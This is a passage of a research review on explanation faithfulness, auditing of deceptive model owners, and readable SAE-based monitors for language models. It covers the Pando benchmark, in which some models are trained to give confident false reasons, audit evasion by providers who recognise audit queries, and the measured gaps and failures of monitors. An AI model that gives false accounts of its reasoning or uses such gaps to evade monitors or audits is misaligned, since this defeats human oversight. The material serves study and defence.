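The averages, known as Shapley values, add up to the difference in risk score between the applicant and the reference. Shanklin and colleagues prove that ranking reasons this way is equivalent to using a version of faithfulness correlation. A lender that adopts this procedure therefore commits to a particular meaning of "principal reason", whether or not it intends to.

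The choice of reference profile can change the main reason given for a decision. Suppose a risk score adds one point for each late payment and one for each $10,000 by which income falls below $100,000. An applicant who earns $30,000 and has two late payments scores seven points higher than someone who earns $80,000 and has none, with five points due to income and two to late payments. If the reference person earns $35,000 instead, income accounts for only half a point and late payments still account for two. The main reason in the notice would be income in the first case and late payments in the second.

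Shanklin and colleagues favour a reference profile close to the approval threshold. An applicant wants to know why the lender refused instead of approving, and a barely approved profile shows where the application fell short. One of the regulation's example methods compares the applicant with people at or just above the passing score. The Wells Fargo procedure allows this, but its published illustration uses a profile at the favourable 75th percentile of every feature.

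Deciding how to treat interacting factors is harder. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high use of available credit add 4 to the risk score only when they occur together. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently. The procedure splits the joint effect equally, giving 2 to each factor, so a notice limited to two reasons lists missed payments and inquiries. But either a longer credit history or lower credit use alone would take the full 4 points off the score, while fixing a listed factor would take off at most 3. If the lender's record of credit use was wrong, the notice would also give the applicant no reason to check it.

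Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would fix this case but fail when either of two bad factors is enough to trigger a penalty. Correcting just one would then change nothing, so neither would appear to matter. Shanklin and colleagues leave open how lenders should rank interacting factors.

A lender can avoid that part of the dispute by using a simple risk score and explaining its total. Points from different conditions add up, so correcting a condition lowers the total by that condition's share. If the notice explains the decision instead, the conditions interact again. In the screener's scoring form, each feature accounts for one of the blocked account's two points, but resetting either feature reverses the decision. The lender would still have to choose a reference.

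### Requiring agreement and validity

Madsen and colleagues, who work at the company Guide Labs, propose two conditions for calling an explanation faithful. Agreement requires the explanation to predict what happens when someone changes the input or an internal variable. If Δ is the observed change in the model's score and Δ̂ is the change that the explanation predicts, then

|Δ − Δ̂| ≤ ξ

must hold for a stated tolerance ξ and a stated family of changes. Validity requires those changes to be ones that the model's training has prepared it for.

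A verdict on faithfulness is much clearer when we state the family of changes it covers. Attributions of 1 for the phone and 1 for the message rate are perfectly faithful when only one feature changes, because they predict the screener's response exactly. They are not perfectly faithful when both change, because they predict a drop of 2 and the actual drop is 1.

Validity addresses a problem that often arises when evaluators replace part of a neural network's input with zeros or random words. The network may never have seen anything like the result during training, so its response may reflect how it handles strange inputs rather than how important the missing part was. Guide Labs trained its language model, Steerling-8B, on text with some words masked, so masking a word gives the model a familiar kind of input.

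A strict validity condition suits a rule list less well. None of the 100 accounts is both verified and fast, so the condition could exclude the test that reveals the missing phone requirement. But Rule 1 explicitly gives the screener's answer for such accounts, so that answer is not a guess about unfamiliar data, and abusers can create these accounts by verifying their phones. Small models are better tested on every combination of conditions, including those absent from the data, and the screener has only four combinations.

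For neural networks, the two conditions are clearly better than asking loosely whether an explanation reflects a model's reasoning. But they don't specify which changes matter to the reader. Guide Labs also designed its model around these conditions, so it has an interest in their adoption.

### Tests with a known answer

Dembinsky and colleagues reviewed 362 publications that introduced measures of explanation quality, or variants of them, and sorted the measures into 41 groups. Eighteen groups directly measure fidelity, the review's term for faithfulness, and three more do so partly. Few of the measures come with a threshold for a good explanation.

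The largest group of publications (119) compares explanations with a known correct answer, such as human annotations or the rule that generated artificial data. These answers can be misleading, because a model may solve a task without using the features that people consider relevant. A smaller group (12) explains a readable model and checks the explanation against the rule the model actually uses.

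*Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) trains language models to follow decision trees chosen by the researchers, then tests whether tools for examining a network's internals can recover those trees. The team trained 720 copies of a two-billion-parameter language model. Each copy answers yes or no to a description with ten named fields, such as whether to buy a car with a given colour and price. Its hidden tree uses one to four of the fields, and the team kept only models that followed their tree on more than 95% of validation inputs.

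The models fall into three equal groups. The first learned only the yes/no answers. The second also learned to give true reasons, and the third learned to give confident reasons based on a different tree with no fields in common.

This design lets the researchers separate what a tool reveals from what someone could learn just by asking the model. They prove that a tool can raise the best achievable accuracy by at most √(I/2), where I is the information it adds about the model's answers beyond what the examples and the model's own explanation provide. If the tool adds no such information, the gain is zero.

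In each test, one language model received ten inputs with the trained model's answers, usually along with the output of one tool, and wrote a rule. A second language model used that rule to predict the trained model's answers to 90 new inputs. The table shows how often the predictions were correct on average, with a margin of error of about two percentage points.

| Information besides the ten examples | No reasons | True reasons | False reasons |
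|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own reasons | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

Asking the model for its reasons worked best when those reasons were true. When they were false, predictions were slightly worse than with no reasons. Gradients, which measure how sensitive the answer is to each field, helped in all three groups, and relevance patching, a related method, helped more. Circuit tracing, which tries to map the network's internal steps, gave no reliable benefit. Neither did a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that rewrites internal activations as a few active features, many of which can be given readable labels.

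Zhong and colleagues also checked whether the recovered rules used the correct fields. They measured this with an F1 score, which falls when a rule includes wrong fields or omits correct ones. For models that gave no reasons, the score was 61.6% with the examples alone and 78.4% with relevance patching. This gain is much larger than the gain in accuracy, because finding the right fields does not reveal the exact thresholds or how the tests combine.

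Deeper trees were much harder to recover. With the examples alone, accuracy fell from 94.4% for trees that use one field to 57.2% for trees that use four. Relevance patching raised accuracy on the four-field trees only to 60.8%. The trees give each answer between 40% and 60% of the time, so always choosing the more common answer would be almost as accurate. Even so, relevance patching raised the F1 score on the four-field trees from 34.0% to 56.7%.

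To find out why most tools failed, the team measured what the tools' scores for individual fields depended on, using the five two-valued fields in the car task. Whether a field was in the hidden tree explained an extra 56% of the variation in the relevance-patching scores and an extra 19% in the gradient scores. For the logit lens, which translates a network's intermediate activations into words, it explained only 2%, while the identity of the field explained 47%. The logit lens mostly showed that the model had read a field such as "colour", not whether that field affected its answer.

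A method with no access to the network's internals did nearly as well as relevance patching, the best tool. It searched for small decision trees that fitted the ten examples and let them vote on each new input. Its accuracy was 77.1% for models that gave no reasons and 78.5% for models that gave false ones, compared with 79.7% and 78.7% for relevance patching. However, the method was designed with the knowledge that the hidden rule was a tree, an advantage that an auditor of an ordinary language model would not have.

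The experiment is still easier than a real audit because the models are small, the fields have names, and every rule uses at most four of them. Zhong and colleagues do not claim that the trained networks work through a tree step by step, so the benchmark tests whether a tool finds the fields that affect the answers, not whether it correctly describes the network's internal steps. The ten examples were random, and an auditor who could choose them might learn more from each.

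An AI coding agent had about 25 hours to find a better method. It tried 78 versions and raised accuracy by only one or two percentage points over relevance patching, mostly within the margin of error. More than 45 failed attempts, including some that used SAE features and attention weights, revealed no new kind of useful information.

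## Whether explanations stay faithful when someone interferes

An explanation can pass every test of faithfulness on ordinary cases and still become unreliable when someone has a reason to distort it. A phisher, who controls only the inputs, might alter a web page so that a security analyst sees different reasons for an alert. A company might want its own model's explanations to mislead, and it controls the model, the explanations and often the auditor's access to both.

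### Attacks that shift the explanation

Rajhans and Khawarey (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, measured how attacks on security classifiers shift the explanations that analysts see. They used one dataset of phishing web addresses and three of network traffic, with 10 to 83 features each. The models were random forests, boosted trees and a small neural network. None of these models is readable, so the researchers explained each prediction post hoc with Shapley values, which divide the model's score among the features.

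The attacker could change every feature by up to 0.3 standard deviations. Three attacks targeted the trees. ZOO estimates a gradient from small test changes, Square Attack makes random changes and keeps those that increase the error, and HopSkipJump uses only the model's final decisions. Two other attacks, which follow the exact gradient, targeted the neural network.

For each attack strength ε, let D(ε) be the average change in a feature's Shapley value. The stability index is

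1 − average of D(ε) / D(ε_max),

where the average covers all strengths from zero to the maximum. Higher values are meant to indicate more stable explanations. The table also gives each model's accuracy under attack, averaged over the same strengths. The stability index comes from the ZOO attack.

| Dataset | Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under ZOO | Accuracy under Square Attack | Stability index |
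|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | forest | 97.7% | 91.5% | 79.3% | 0.287 |
| | boosted trees | 98.1% | 98.0% | 36.2% | 0.111 |
| UNSW-NB15 | forest | 96.4% | 80.6% | 18.4% | 0.142 |
| | boosted trees | 97.4% | 88.6% | 29.9% | 0.068 |
| NF-ToN-IoT | forest | 99.8% | 67.9% | 48.2% | 0.214 |
| | boosted trees | 99.8% | 97.3% | 46.0% | 0.159 |
| HIKARI-2021 | forest | 99.8% | 65.4% | 49.2% | 0.140 |
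| | boosted trees | 99.9% | 99.7% | 43.8% | 0.056 |

Boosted trees look almost completely robust under ZOO because their output is constant between thresholds, which makes ZOO's gradient estimates close to zero. They are fragile under Square Attack, and HopSkipJump usually did more damage than ZOO but less than Square Attack. ZOO still changed the trees' Shapley values, even on the phishing data, where accuracy hardly fell. Rajhans and Khawarey conclude that an attack too weak to change a prediction can still mislead an analyst about the reasons for it.

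The index measures how early an explanation moves as the attack gets stronger, but not how far, so it cannot show whether an analyst would notice the change. A model whose Shapley values drift steadily scores 0.5 whether the total drift is tiny or huge. A model that reaches its full drift at the weakest attack gets the lowest score. With the ten attack strengths in this study, a standard approximation of the average puts that minimum at 0.056, which is the score of the boosted trees on HIKARI-2021.

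The comparison between forests and boosted trees is also uncertain. Under Square Attack, forests scored higher on two datasets, the models tied on NF-ToN-IoT, and boosted trees scored higher on HIKARI-2021. Rajhans and Khawarey attribute that reversal to the index's scaling, since the boosted trees' Shapley values moved about ten times as far as the forest's. But the boosted trees' values are in log-odds and the forest's are in probabilities, and the paper warns against comparing the two directly. When they repeated the ZOO comparison with five random seeds, forests scored higher with all five on UNSW-NB15 but with only three on NF-ToN-IoT.

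The neural network has no stability index, so the study cannot rank it against the trees. Its accuracy averaged 61.0% under the stronger attack on the phishing data, down from 85.7%. Its explanations drifted more as the attack strengthened, mostly in a few features. An earlier paper on the same network, *Empirical Analysis of Adversarial Robustness and Explainability Drift in Cybersecurity Classifiers* (2026), reports that these features overlap with those that most affect the prediction. The overlap seems only partial, because the paper lists different features as the most influential and the most unstable.

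### Why a changed explanation can still be faithful

An attack can change the reason for a model's decision, and a faithful explanation then has to change too. Suppose an honest user's account has a verified phone and sends 20 messages an hour. Rule 1 of the account screener allows it. If the account loses its verification, the screener still allows it, but by default rather than under Rule 1. A notice that still read "allowed because the phone is verified" would be stable, but it would now be false.

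*Beyond Detection Accuracy* (2026) distinguishes tests that try to change the model's decision from tests that measure how much an explanation varies while the prediction stays the same. The second kind rules out a changed decision as the cause of a changed explanation, but the example shows that the model's reasons can still change. A better test would measure faithfulness separately on the original and altered inputs, using the same criterion and baseline for both.

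In the experiments on trees, the method calculates exact Shapley values for each input, so the drift reflects real changes in those values and not errors in calculating them. For the neural network, the method estimates the values from 200 samples per explanation, so some of the drift may be estimation error.

A faithful explanation can still help an attacker. If a phisher changes a page so that the classifier responds mainly to the page's length, an explanation that lists length as the main factor is faithful, but it may lead the analyst to investigate the wrong thing.

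### When the owner wants to mislead

The owner of a model can make post-hoc explanations misrepresent the model, according to earlier research cited in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024). Their example is a company that screens job applicants and would like its explanations to suggest fair hiring. Readers may not notice, because people tend to trust a prediction more when it comes with an explanation, often without examining the explanation closely, according to research reviewed by Dembinsky and colleagues.

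Dembinsky and colleagues also point out that different methods can give conflicting explanations of the same prediction by the same model. An auditor who gets a different explanation from another method therefore has not shown that the owner lied.

### How many cases an auditor needs

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg ask what an auditor can learn from a random sample of cases, with the model's decision and explanation for each. They treat an explanation as a region around the case and a simple rule meant to match the model there. The auditor checks whether the model's other decisions in the region follow the rule.

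Suppose the account service explains a block by saying that it blocks unverified accounts that send more than 50 messages an hour. This explanation covers 28 of the 100 accounts, so even a small sample gives the auditor many chances to find an exception. If the explanation covers only unverified accounts that joined this morning and send 79 to 81 messages an hour, it might apply to one account in 10,000, and the auditor would need to sample about 10,000 random accounts to expect to see one.

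Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that the number of cases an auditor needs can grow roughly in proportion to 1/λ, where λ is the smallest share of the data that any explanation's region covers. They also give a method that needs only about that many, apart from factors that depend on the required precision. The lower bound applies to the worst-case choice of model and explanations, and it assumes that at least one feature varies continuously. It does not cover explanations based on Shapley values, because these do not specify a region.

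The region an explanation covers can become extremely small when there are many features. In one of the paper's examples, the data lie on three concentric spheres, and the middle sphere has a different label from the other two. Each explanation draws a ball around a point on the outer sphere and separates the labels inside it with a flat boundary. With d features, any such explanation is either wrong on at least a sixth of the data in its region or covers at most 3^(1−d) of all the data. With 20 features, that is less than one case in a billion.

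An explanation must pass this audit to be trustworthy, but passing does not guarantee that it is. For example, the explanation "more than 50 messages an hour" would pass on the 100 accounts even though it omits the phone requirement.

### Auditing a published rule list

When a service publishes its whole rule list, an auditor can apply the list to any account and compare the result with the service's actual decision. Suppose the service has secretly lowered its message threshold from 50 to 29, and 1% of accounts are unverified and send between 30 and 50 messages an hour. The deployed system blocks these accounts even though the published list allows them.

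Each random query has a 99% chance of missing the difference. The chance that n independent queries reveal it at least once is

1 − 0.99ⁿ.

For n = 299, this probability is just over 95%. If the two systems differ on a share p of cases, the auditor needs about 3/p queries for the same probability. If they differ on one case in 1,000, the auditor needs 2,995 queries, and with 299 would find a difference only 26% of the time. The number of queries needed does not depend on how many features or rules the system has.

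If all 299 decisions match, the auditor can reject a difference of 1% or more at the usual 5% level. A smaller difference may remain, and a difference of half a percent would affect 50,000 people on a service with ten million accounts.

The calculation relies on the auditor's queries resembling real traffic. The auditor's own test accounts may all be new and slow, in which case they would miss a difference that affects only old or fast accounts. Decisions that real users donate may be more realistic, but volunteers may not be typical either. The auditor also has to know each account's features as the service records them, and the deployed system must not change during or after the audit.

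Because the rule list is readable, the auditor can add targeted tests. Testing one unverified account at 45 messages an hour would expose the secret threshold, and testing accounts at 50 and 51 would check the published one. Random queries can still find differences nobody thought to look for, such as a hidden rule about the account's language.

### When the service recognises the auditor

The service must also treat the auditor's queries like real traffic, and companies have not always done so. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 Reuters report about Meta's public library of advertisements. According to the report, Meta monitored the terms that Japanese regulators used to search for scam advertisements, ran the same searches and deleted what it found.

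Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) prove in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* that a platform can always appear both fair and honest if it knows which answers the auditor would consider plausible. The proof assumes that the platform can recognise the audit queries and that at least one fair model would give plausible answers. The researchers suggest that auditors check the platform's answers against a private set of labelled cases.

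Secret labels cannot help an auditor check a published rule list, because the service can work out the expected answers from the list. If the service can recognise the auditor's queries, it can follow the list for those and treat other users differently. The auditor therefore has to hide who is asking, or collect decisions the service has already given to ordinary users.

Suppose each query has a probability q of looking like ordinary traffic to the service. The chance of finding a 1% difference with n queries becomes

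1 − (1 − 0.01q)ⁿ.

If the service recognises half the queries, an auditor using 299 queries finds the difference only 78% of the time and needs 598 to reach 95% again. If the service recognises every query, the auditor can't find the difference with any number of them. Godinot and colleagues use a formula of the same form for fairness audits in which the auditor secretly includes cases where the service's everyday answers are already known.

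A provider can easily cheat a fairness audit if it knows which cases are being checked. Suppose an auditor measures the difference between two groups' acceptance rates on 400 cases, half from each group. If the difference is one percentage point over the allowed limit, the provider can hide the excess by changing only two answers. Godinot and colleagues propose that the provider first commit to answers for a much larger set of cases. The auditor then retrieves some of those answers using a cryptographic method that hides from the provider which ones were chosen.

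When 400 of the 2,000 cases are hidden, their theorem shows that changing 220 answers is enough for the provider to pass with 95% probability. If the auditor knows the true answers to five cases and the provider has a 20% chance of recognising each, the chance of catching the provider rises from 2% to about 37%. The real improvement may be smaller, because the theorem does not rule out passing with fewer changes. The method also does little for the rule-list audit, since a dishonest service could answer all 2,000 cases from its published list.

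### What publication secures

Without publication, a company can also change its model after the audit. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the company must repeat any answer it has already given but can otherwise switch to another model of the same declared type. If that type can fit any set of answers, no method of choosing queries does better than random sampling. Even after the auditor has checked 10% of each group, the company can then still shift the difference in acceptance rates between the groups across 90% of its possible range. In the paper's experiments, more flexible models left more room for manipulation, while linear models left very little on the two larger datasets.

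A published rule list commits the service to a specific decision on every input, including those that no auditor has tried. Any user who knows their own features can check their decision against the list, and one confirmed mismatch proves that the service departed from it. A post-hoc explanation of one decision commits the service to much less, sometimes to nothing beyond that case.

Much of this benefit comes from publishing the model, though, not from its readability. If a company published a large neural network, an auditor could run the same 299-query test against it, and anyone could recompute its post-hoc explanations with an agreed method. With a readable rule, people can also work out what it does without relying on an explanation method, and auditors can see which cases to test. With the neural network, someone has to check both that the company uses it and that the explanations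 describe it well.

Defenders of post-hoc methods can reply that many companies will not publish their models. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg expect strong resistance where a model is valuable intellectual property. They favour giving an independent auditor more access to the model. The auditor could then check explanations without making the model public, though users would have to trust the auditor.

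Post-hoc explanations can also greatly reduce the number of queries an audit needs if the model's owner is honest. In *XAudit*, Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022) study how an auditor can find out whether a model uses a particular feature, such as a postcode. Without explanations, the auditor can compare random pairs of inputs that differ only in that feature. If the effect appears in 1% of pairs, the auditor needs about 300 pairs to have a 95% chance of finding it, by the same calculation as before.

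For a linear classifier, one explanation can be enough to tell an auditor whether a feature has zero weight. If the owner returns the nearest input that gets a different decision, the difference between the two inputs is parallel to the model's weight vector, so any feature that stays the same has zero weight. For a decision tree, the owner can return the path behind each decision, and the auditor then needs a number of queries at most proportional to the number of nodes. Yadav and colleagues assume that these explanations are truthful, so their results are more useful to a cooperative company than to an auditor who suspects deception.

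The defenders' best argument is that Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg's negative results matter most for images and other data with many features, where a short rule list would rarely be accurate enough to replace the model. On tables with few features, where a small readable model is a realistic alternative, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg accept that explanations covering broad regions can be both useful and auditable. A lender with ten columns of data could therefore offer checkable explanations without publishing its model, if each explanation states a rule broad enough to test against other applicants' decisions.

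## Building readable detectors to monitor language models

A developer building a readable monitor for a language model, such as one that flags instructions for breaking into computer systems, has only the text and the numbers that the model computes while processing it. The developer first has to turn these into features that a person can understand. A lender can write a short rule without this step because its data already come in named columns, such as income.

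### Where readable inputs come from

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each token, every layer produces a list of numbers called activations. Google's open model Gemma-2-9B has 42 layers, and each produces 3,584 numbers per token. A probe is a small classifier trained on these activations. A dense probe uses all the numbers from a layer, for instance by multiplying each by a weight and adding the results. *Language Model Security Modules* (Zhang, Ruan et al., 2026) reports that providers have started to use probes in production, where they are far cheaper to run than a separate model that checks the text. But a single activation rarely corresponds to a recognisable concept, so a reader learns almost nothing from a dense probe's 3,584 weights.

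A sparse autoencoder (SAE) gives a developer more readable inputs. The SAEs for Gemma-2-9B turn each layer's 3,584 numbers into 16,384 features, only a few of which are active at any token. Another language model can describe a feature by summarising the texts that activate it most strongly, producing descriptions such as "promotional offers related to insurance or service policies". Some descriptions are vague or wrong, and some features have no clear meaning.

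A developer can also pick individual neurons from the language model itself. This avoids the need for an SAE, but neurons come without descriptions.

Yes/no questions about the text are the easiest inputs to read. Griffin, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Rule Forest*, used them to predict which company founders would succeed, not to monitor language models. They showed a language model 20 founder profiles at a time and asked for ten questions, such as whether the founder has a PhD from a prestigious institution. After 25 rounds they had 240 usable questions, and removing those with nearly the same meaning left 62. A language model then answered the questions for each founder. The final model is a risk score with equal weights that gives one point for each "yes" and predicts success above a certain total.

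About one in 50 founders succeeded. Among those shortlisted using the score, about one in ten did. That rose to about one in six after an expert added a few questions.

A company could monitor any language model this way, since the method needs only the text. But the method is slow. Answering the questions for 8,204 founders took about 67 hours with one call at a time, though it cost only about $21. Checking each response against ten questions would take ten extra language model calls, whereas a probe uses numbers the monitored model has already computed.

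### Building a logical rule from SAE features

*GATEWATCH* (Spanioli and David, 2026) describes a monitor made of a few logic gates. A gate takes one or two on/off inputs and gives one on/off output. An AND gate is on if both inputs are on, an OR gate if at least one is, and an XOR gate if exactly one is. A NOT gate reverses its single input. The account screener needs one AND gate, which blocks an account that is both unverified and fast.

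GateWatch builds a monitor from labelled examples in four steps:

1. **Turn features into bits.** A feature "fires" at a token if its activation exceeds a threshold that comes with the SAE. For each feature, GateWatch records whether it fires at the last token, whether it fires anywhere, and whether it fires at least twice. With 42 layers, this gives about two million bits per text.
2. **Rank the bits.** GateWatch scores each bit j by how differently it behaves in the two classes, |P(bit j is on, given label 1) − P(bit j is on, given label 0)|, and keeps the K bits with the highest scores. A bit that is on in 70% of spam messages and 10% of others scores 0.6.
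3. **Build candidate rules** from those bits, using three methods.
4. **Choose a rule.** GateWatch discards rules with more gates than the developer allows and takes the one with the highest accuracy on separate validation examples. It also chooses K this way.

The methods in step 3 are called Compile, Search and Train. Compile starts with a logistic regression, which gives each bit a weight, and rounds the weights to whole numbers. Software for designing computer chips then converts the calculation into gates. Suppose the rounded score is 2a + 2b − 3 and the monitor flags a text when the score is at least zero. This happens only when a and b are both on, so the calculation reduces to one AND gate.

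Real scores often produce thousands of gates, which Compile has to prune. For each gate, it tries replacing the output with 0, with 1 or with either of the gate's inputs, and measures how much validation accuracy drops. It makes the replacements that reduce accuracy least, uses the chip software to simplify the remaining gates, and repeats. In one illustration, replacing a single gate makes others redundant and shrinks a rule from seven gates to one.

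Search looks directly for short formulas that fit the examples. Train uses a network in which each node starts as a weighted mixture of all 16 logical functions of two inputs. After training, each node keeps only the function with the largest weight.

Most tasks had 924 examples for building rules and 100 for choosing between them. With 100 examples, a measured accuracy of 80% has a standard error of about four percentage points, so the choice between rules with similar accuracy is partly luck.

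### What a logical rule can express

Suppose a company wants to know when its model answers in the wrong language. Let a be on if the user writes in French, and b if the model answers in French. The monitor should flag a conversation when exactly one is on.

| User writes in French (a) | Model answers in French (b) | Flag |
|---|---|---|
| no | no | no |
| yes | no | yes |
| no | yes | yes |
| yes | yes | no |

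One XOR gate does this, but no additive score can. A score with weights u and v flags a conversation when ua + vb is greater than a threshold t. The first row stays unflagged only if t is at least 0, and the two middle rows are flagged only if u and v are each greater than t. But u + v is then greater than 2t, which is at least t, so the score also flags the last row.

In practice, GateWatch might never find this rule. If French-speaking users appear in half of the flagged conversations and half of the unflagged ones, and so do French answers, each bit scores zero in step 2 and GateWatch discards both before building any rules. Spanioli and David acknowledge that ranking bits one at a time can miss useful combinations.

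### GateWatch on 24 tasks

Spanioli and David tested GateWatch on 24 yes/no tasks, including detecting spam, toxic comments and false answers. They compared it with dense probes and with a logistic regression on all 16,384 SAE features. Both baselines used only the last token at layer 20.

| Monitor | Activations available | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Best dense probe for each task | layer 20, last token | 83.84% |
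| Full SAE probe | layer 20, last token | 81.66% |
| GateWatch, up to 10 gates | all layers and tokens | 80.77% |
| GateWatch, up to 5 gates | all layers and tokens | 80.49% |
| GateWatch, up to 5 gates | all layers, last token | 78.54% |
| GateWatch, up to 5 gates | layer 20, last token | 74.02% |

The GateWatch figures in the table are for Search, the best of the three methods on average. With up to five gates and access to all layers and tokens, Compile averaged 78.48% and Train 78.42%. Search's rules, also limited to five gates, used an average of 3.8 features and 3.5 gates. They averaged 1.17 percentage points below the full SAE probe but matched or beat it on ten tasks. The 95% confidence interval for the average difference runs from 3.6 points worse to 1.3 points better, so the experiment does not establish which is more accurate.

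GateWatch had a large advantage in this comparison because it could choose bits from every layer and token. When it had only the last token at layer 20, like the SAE probe, it trailed by 7.64 points. The finished monitors relied on the wider access, with only 2.7% of their features coming from layer 20 and 61% using the bits that cover all tokens. The other probes might also have been more accurate with this access, but Spanioli and David did not test that.

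One of the ten wins also means little, because 98.8% of the test examples for detecting AI-generated text belong to one class. A classifier that always predicted that class would score about the same as GateWatch's 98.84%.

GateWatch did especially well at sorting support tickets into IT and human resources. One of its rules for this task, from Train, is a single OR gate over two features. One feature's description mentions employment discrimination and related legal terms. The rule was 72.7% accurate, compared with 62.0% for the full SAE probe. Reading such rules can also reveal that a monitor relies on a shortcut in its data.

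### The cost of running many monitors

A company may want to run hundreds of monitors at once. GateWatch computes only the SAE features that its rules use, and monitors can share these features. One monitor uses about 26 KiB of memory, compared with about 115,000 KiB for the full SAE probe. Much of that difference comes from loading the whole SAE. An SAE probe that kept only its selected features, 265 on average, would use about 1,800 KiB.

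The next table shows the effect of running 1,000 monitors alongside Gemma-2-9B on one graphics processor. Each monitor used every layer and token. Throughput is the amount of text the system generates in a given time. The cache stores information about earlier tokens, and its size limits how many requests the system can handle at once. The last column gives the increase in the 99th-percentile time per token at eight requests a second.

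| Monitor | Throughput kept | Cache kept | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GateWatch | 97.1% | 99.8% | 5.5% |
| Dense logistic regression | 95.8% | 99.3% | 8.4% |
| Small neural network | 81.3% | 68.5% | 23.7% |
| SAE probe, selected features only | 66.1% | 72.2% | 95.5% |

GateWatch needs far fewer resources to run than neural networks or ordinary SAE probes, but only slightly fewer than dense logistic regression. If the monitors use only layer 20, dense logistic regression needs fewer resources, with 1,000 probes taking 6.8 MiB compared with 26 MiB for GateWatch. Most of the 1,000 GateWatch monitors were synthetic copies, and the other monitors had random weights outside layer 20, so the test measures resource use and not accuracy.

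### A toxicity detector with one kind of gate

*Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) builds an even simpler rule from SAE features. It flags a text as toxic if any of a few selected features activates on any token.

The team used two of its own language models, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B, and about 5,000 texts in each of 13 languages. It selected features with 4,000 of the texts, half of them toxic, and tested the rule on the remaining 1,000. For each feature, it calculated

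P(feature fires, given toxic) − P(feature fires, given clean)

and kept the features with the largest differences in one layer. GateWatch's ranking is almost the same, except that it also keeps features that fire mainly on the other class. An OR rule has no use for those.

The team measured performance with the F1 score, which falls when a rule flags clean texts or misses toxic ones. In English, the best layer of each model scored above 0.90. Flagging every text would score 0.67 on this balanced data. The team tried one, two, five and ten features per rule, and using more than a very small number of features helped little. Each extra feature can only add flags, so it may catch more toxic texts but also flag more clean ones.

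To find a good layer without testing them all, the team chose the layer whose best single feature had the largest difference in firing. This was usually the best layer or close to it. In languages where no layer worked well alone, combining the best feature from each of several layers often helped. With a tenth of the selection data, performance averaged about 99% of the original across the 13 languages.

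Features selected in English also worked fairly well in several European languages, including Russian and French. They worked less well in Arabic and Chinese, and especially badly in Amharic. They transferred better in the larger model. A developer could therefore start with the English features but would have to select new ones for many languages.

### Applying a rule to the right request

A monitor can detect a harmful response and still fail to stop it. Serving systems process many users' requests together in a batch, with one row of activations for each request. As some requests finish and others join, a request can move to a different row. If the system stores a monitor's results by row, one user's harmful text could cause the system to refuse another user's request.

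Zhang and colleagues built LMSM, which is short for Language Model Security Modules, to prevent this. The name refers to a framework in the Linux operating system that lets different security rules share the same checkpoints. LMSM handles each request as follows:

1. It creates an empty record under the request's own identifier and deletes it when the request ends.
2. At each step, it adds the request's evidence, such as the values of the chosen features, to that record.
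3. It applies the rules at the points the operator has chosen, and notes whether each check actually ran.
4. It holds back the whole response until generation ends, then releases it or sends a fixed refusal.

If a check fails to run, LMSM refuses the request. If a response ends before the first check, the operator's policy determines what happens. Rules can refuse a request or stop a response but can never approve one, so adding a rule never makes the policy less strict.

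Across 37,488 test runs, no evidence or decision reached the wrong request. Zhang and colleagues then stored the evidence by row and stopped clearing it between requests. With the same detectors and rules, 904 of 1,704 decisions changed, and the system released 878 responses to harmful prompts that it had previously refused. These failures came from ordinary batching, and nobody was trying to deceive the detectors.

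### Rules for particular kinds of harm

LMSM can use both readable rules and dense probes. Zhang and colleagues wrote readable rules for two small language models. The rules for Gemma-3-4B use features from an SAE, and those for Qwen3-4B use features from a transcoder, a related network that also rewrites activations as sparse features. Other researchers had released the SAE and the transcoder, neither of which was designed for safety work.

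Each model has six rules that together use only 15 features. Four rules cover categories of harm and two cover copyrighted text. A rule fires when enough of its features have reached their thresholds at some point during the request. The execution record shows which rule caused a refusal and at which step.

To measure each rule separately, the team ran the models without enforcing any rules and then worked out which responses each rule would have blocked. For all six rules together, this method agreed with the deployed system to within one percentage point. Attack success is the share of harmful prompts for which the system releases a harmful response, as judged by another language model. False refusals are the share of 250 harmless prompts that get a refusal.

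On Qwen3-4B, the cybercrime rule reduced attack success on cybercrime prompts from 46.5% to 1.0%. It raised false refusals from 0.8% to 2.7%, or from about two harmless prompts to seven. On Gemma-3-4B, the chemical and biological rule reduced attack success in its category from 46.3% to 25.9%, so more than half of the attacks that had succeeded without the rule still did. It raised false refusals by 0.9 percentage points.

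These two results come from different models, so they do not show whether a transcoder works better than an SAE. How often the rules fire is more informative.

| Rule | Model | Fires on its own category | Fires on harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybercrime | Qwen3-4B | 89% | 2% |
| Cybercrime | Gemma-3-4B | 90% | 9% |
| Chemical and biological | Qwen3-4B | 58% | 3% |
| Chemical and biological | Gemma-3-4B | 52% | 1% |

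The two cybercrime rules each fire on about nine in ten prompts in their category, and the two chemical and biological rules each fire on just over half of theirs. The subject therefore seems to affect how often a rule fires more than the type of feature does. The Gemma cybercrime rule also fires on 47% of prompts about other illegal activity, so it is less specific than its name suggests.

The team may have used some of the test prompts to choose features and thresholds. Without those prompts, the Gemma chemical and biological rule reduced attack success from 48.8% to 29.3% and added 1.6 points of false refusals. These results are similar to those with the prompts included, but slightly worse.

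The system's best-known results come from dense probes, not its readable rules. Zhang and colleagues trained probes for 15 kinds of harm on Qwen3-4B and checked each response once, after 64 tokens. On HarmBench, a standard set of harmful prompts, attack success fell from 39.4% to 3.3%, while false refusals rose from 0.8% to 3.1%. These figures combine all the categories and don't measure how well the readable rules work.

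### Detecting the misuse of tools

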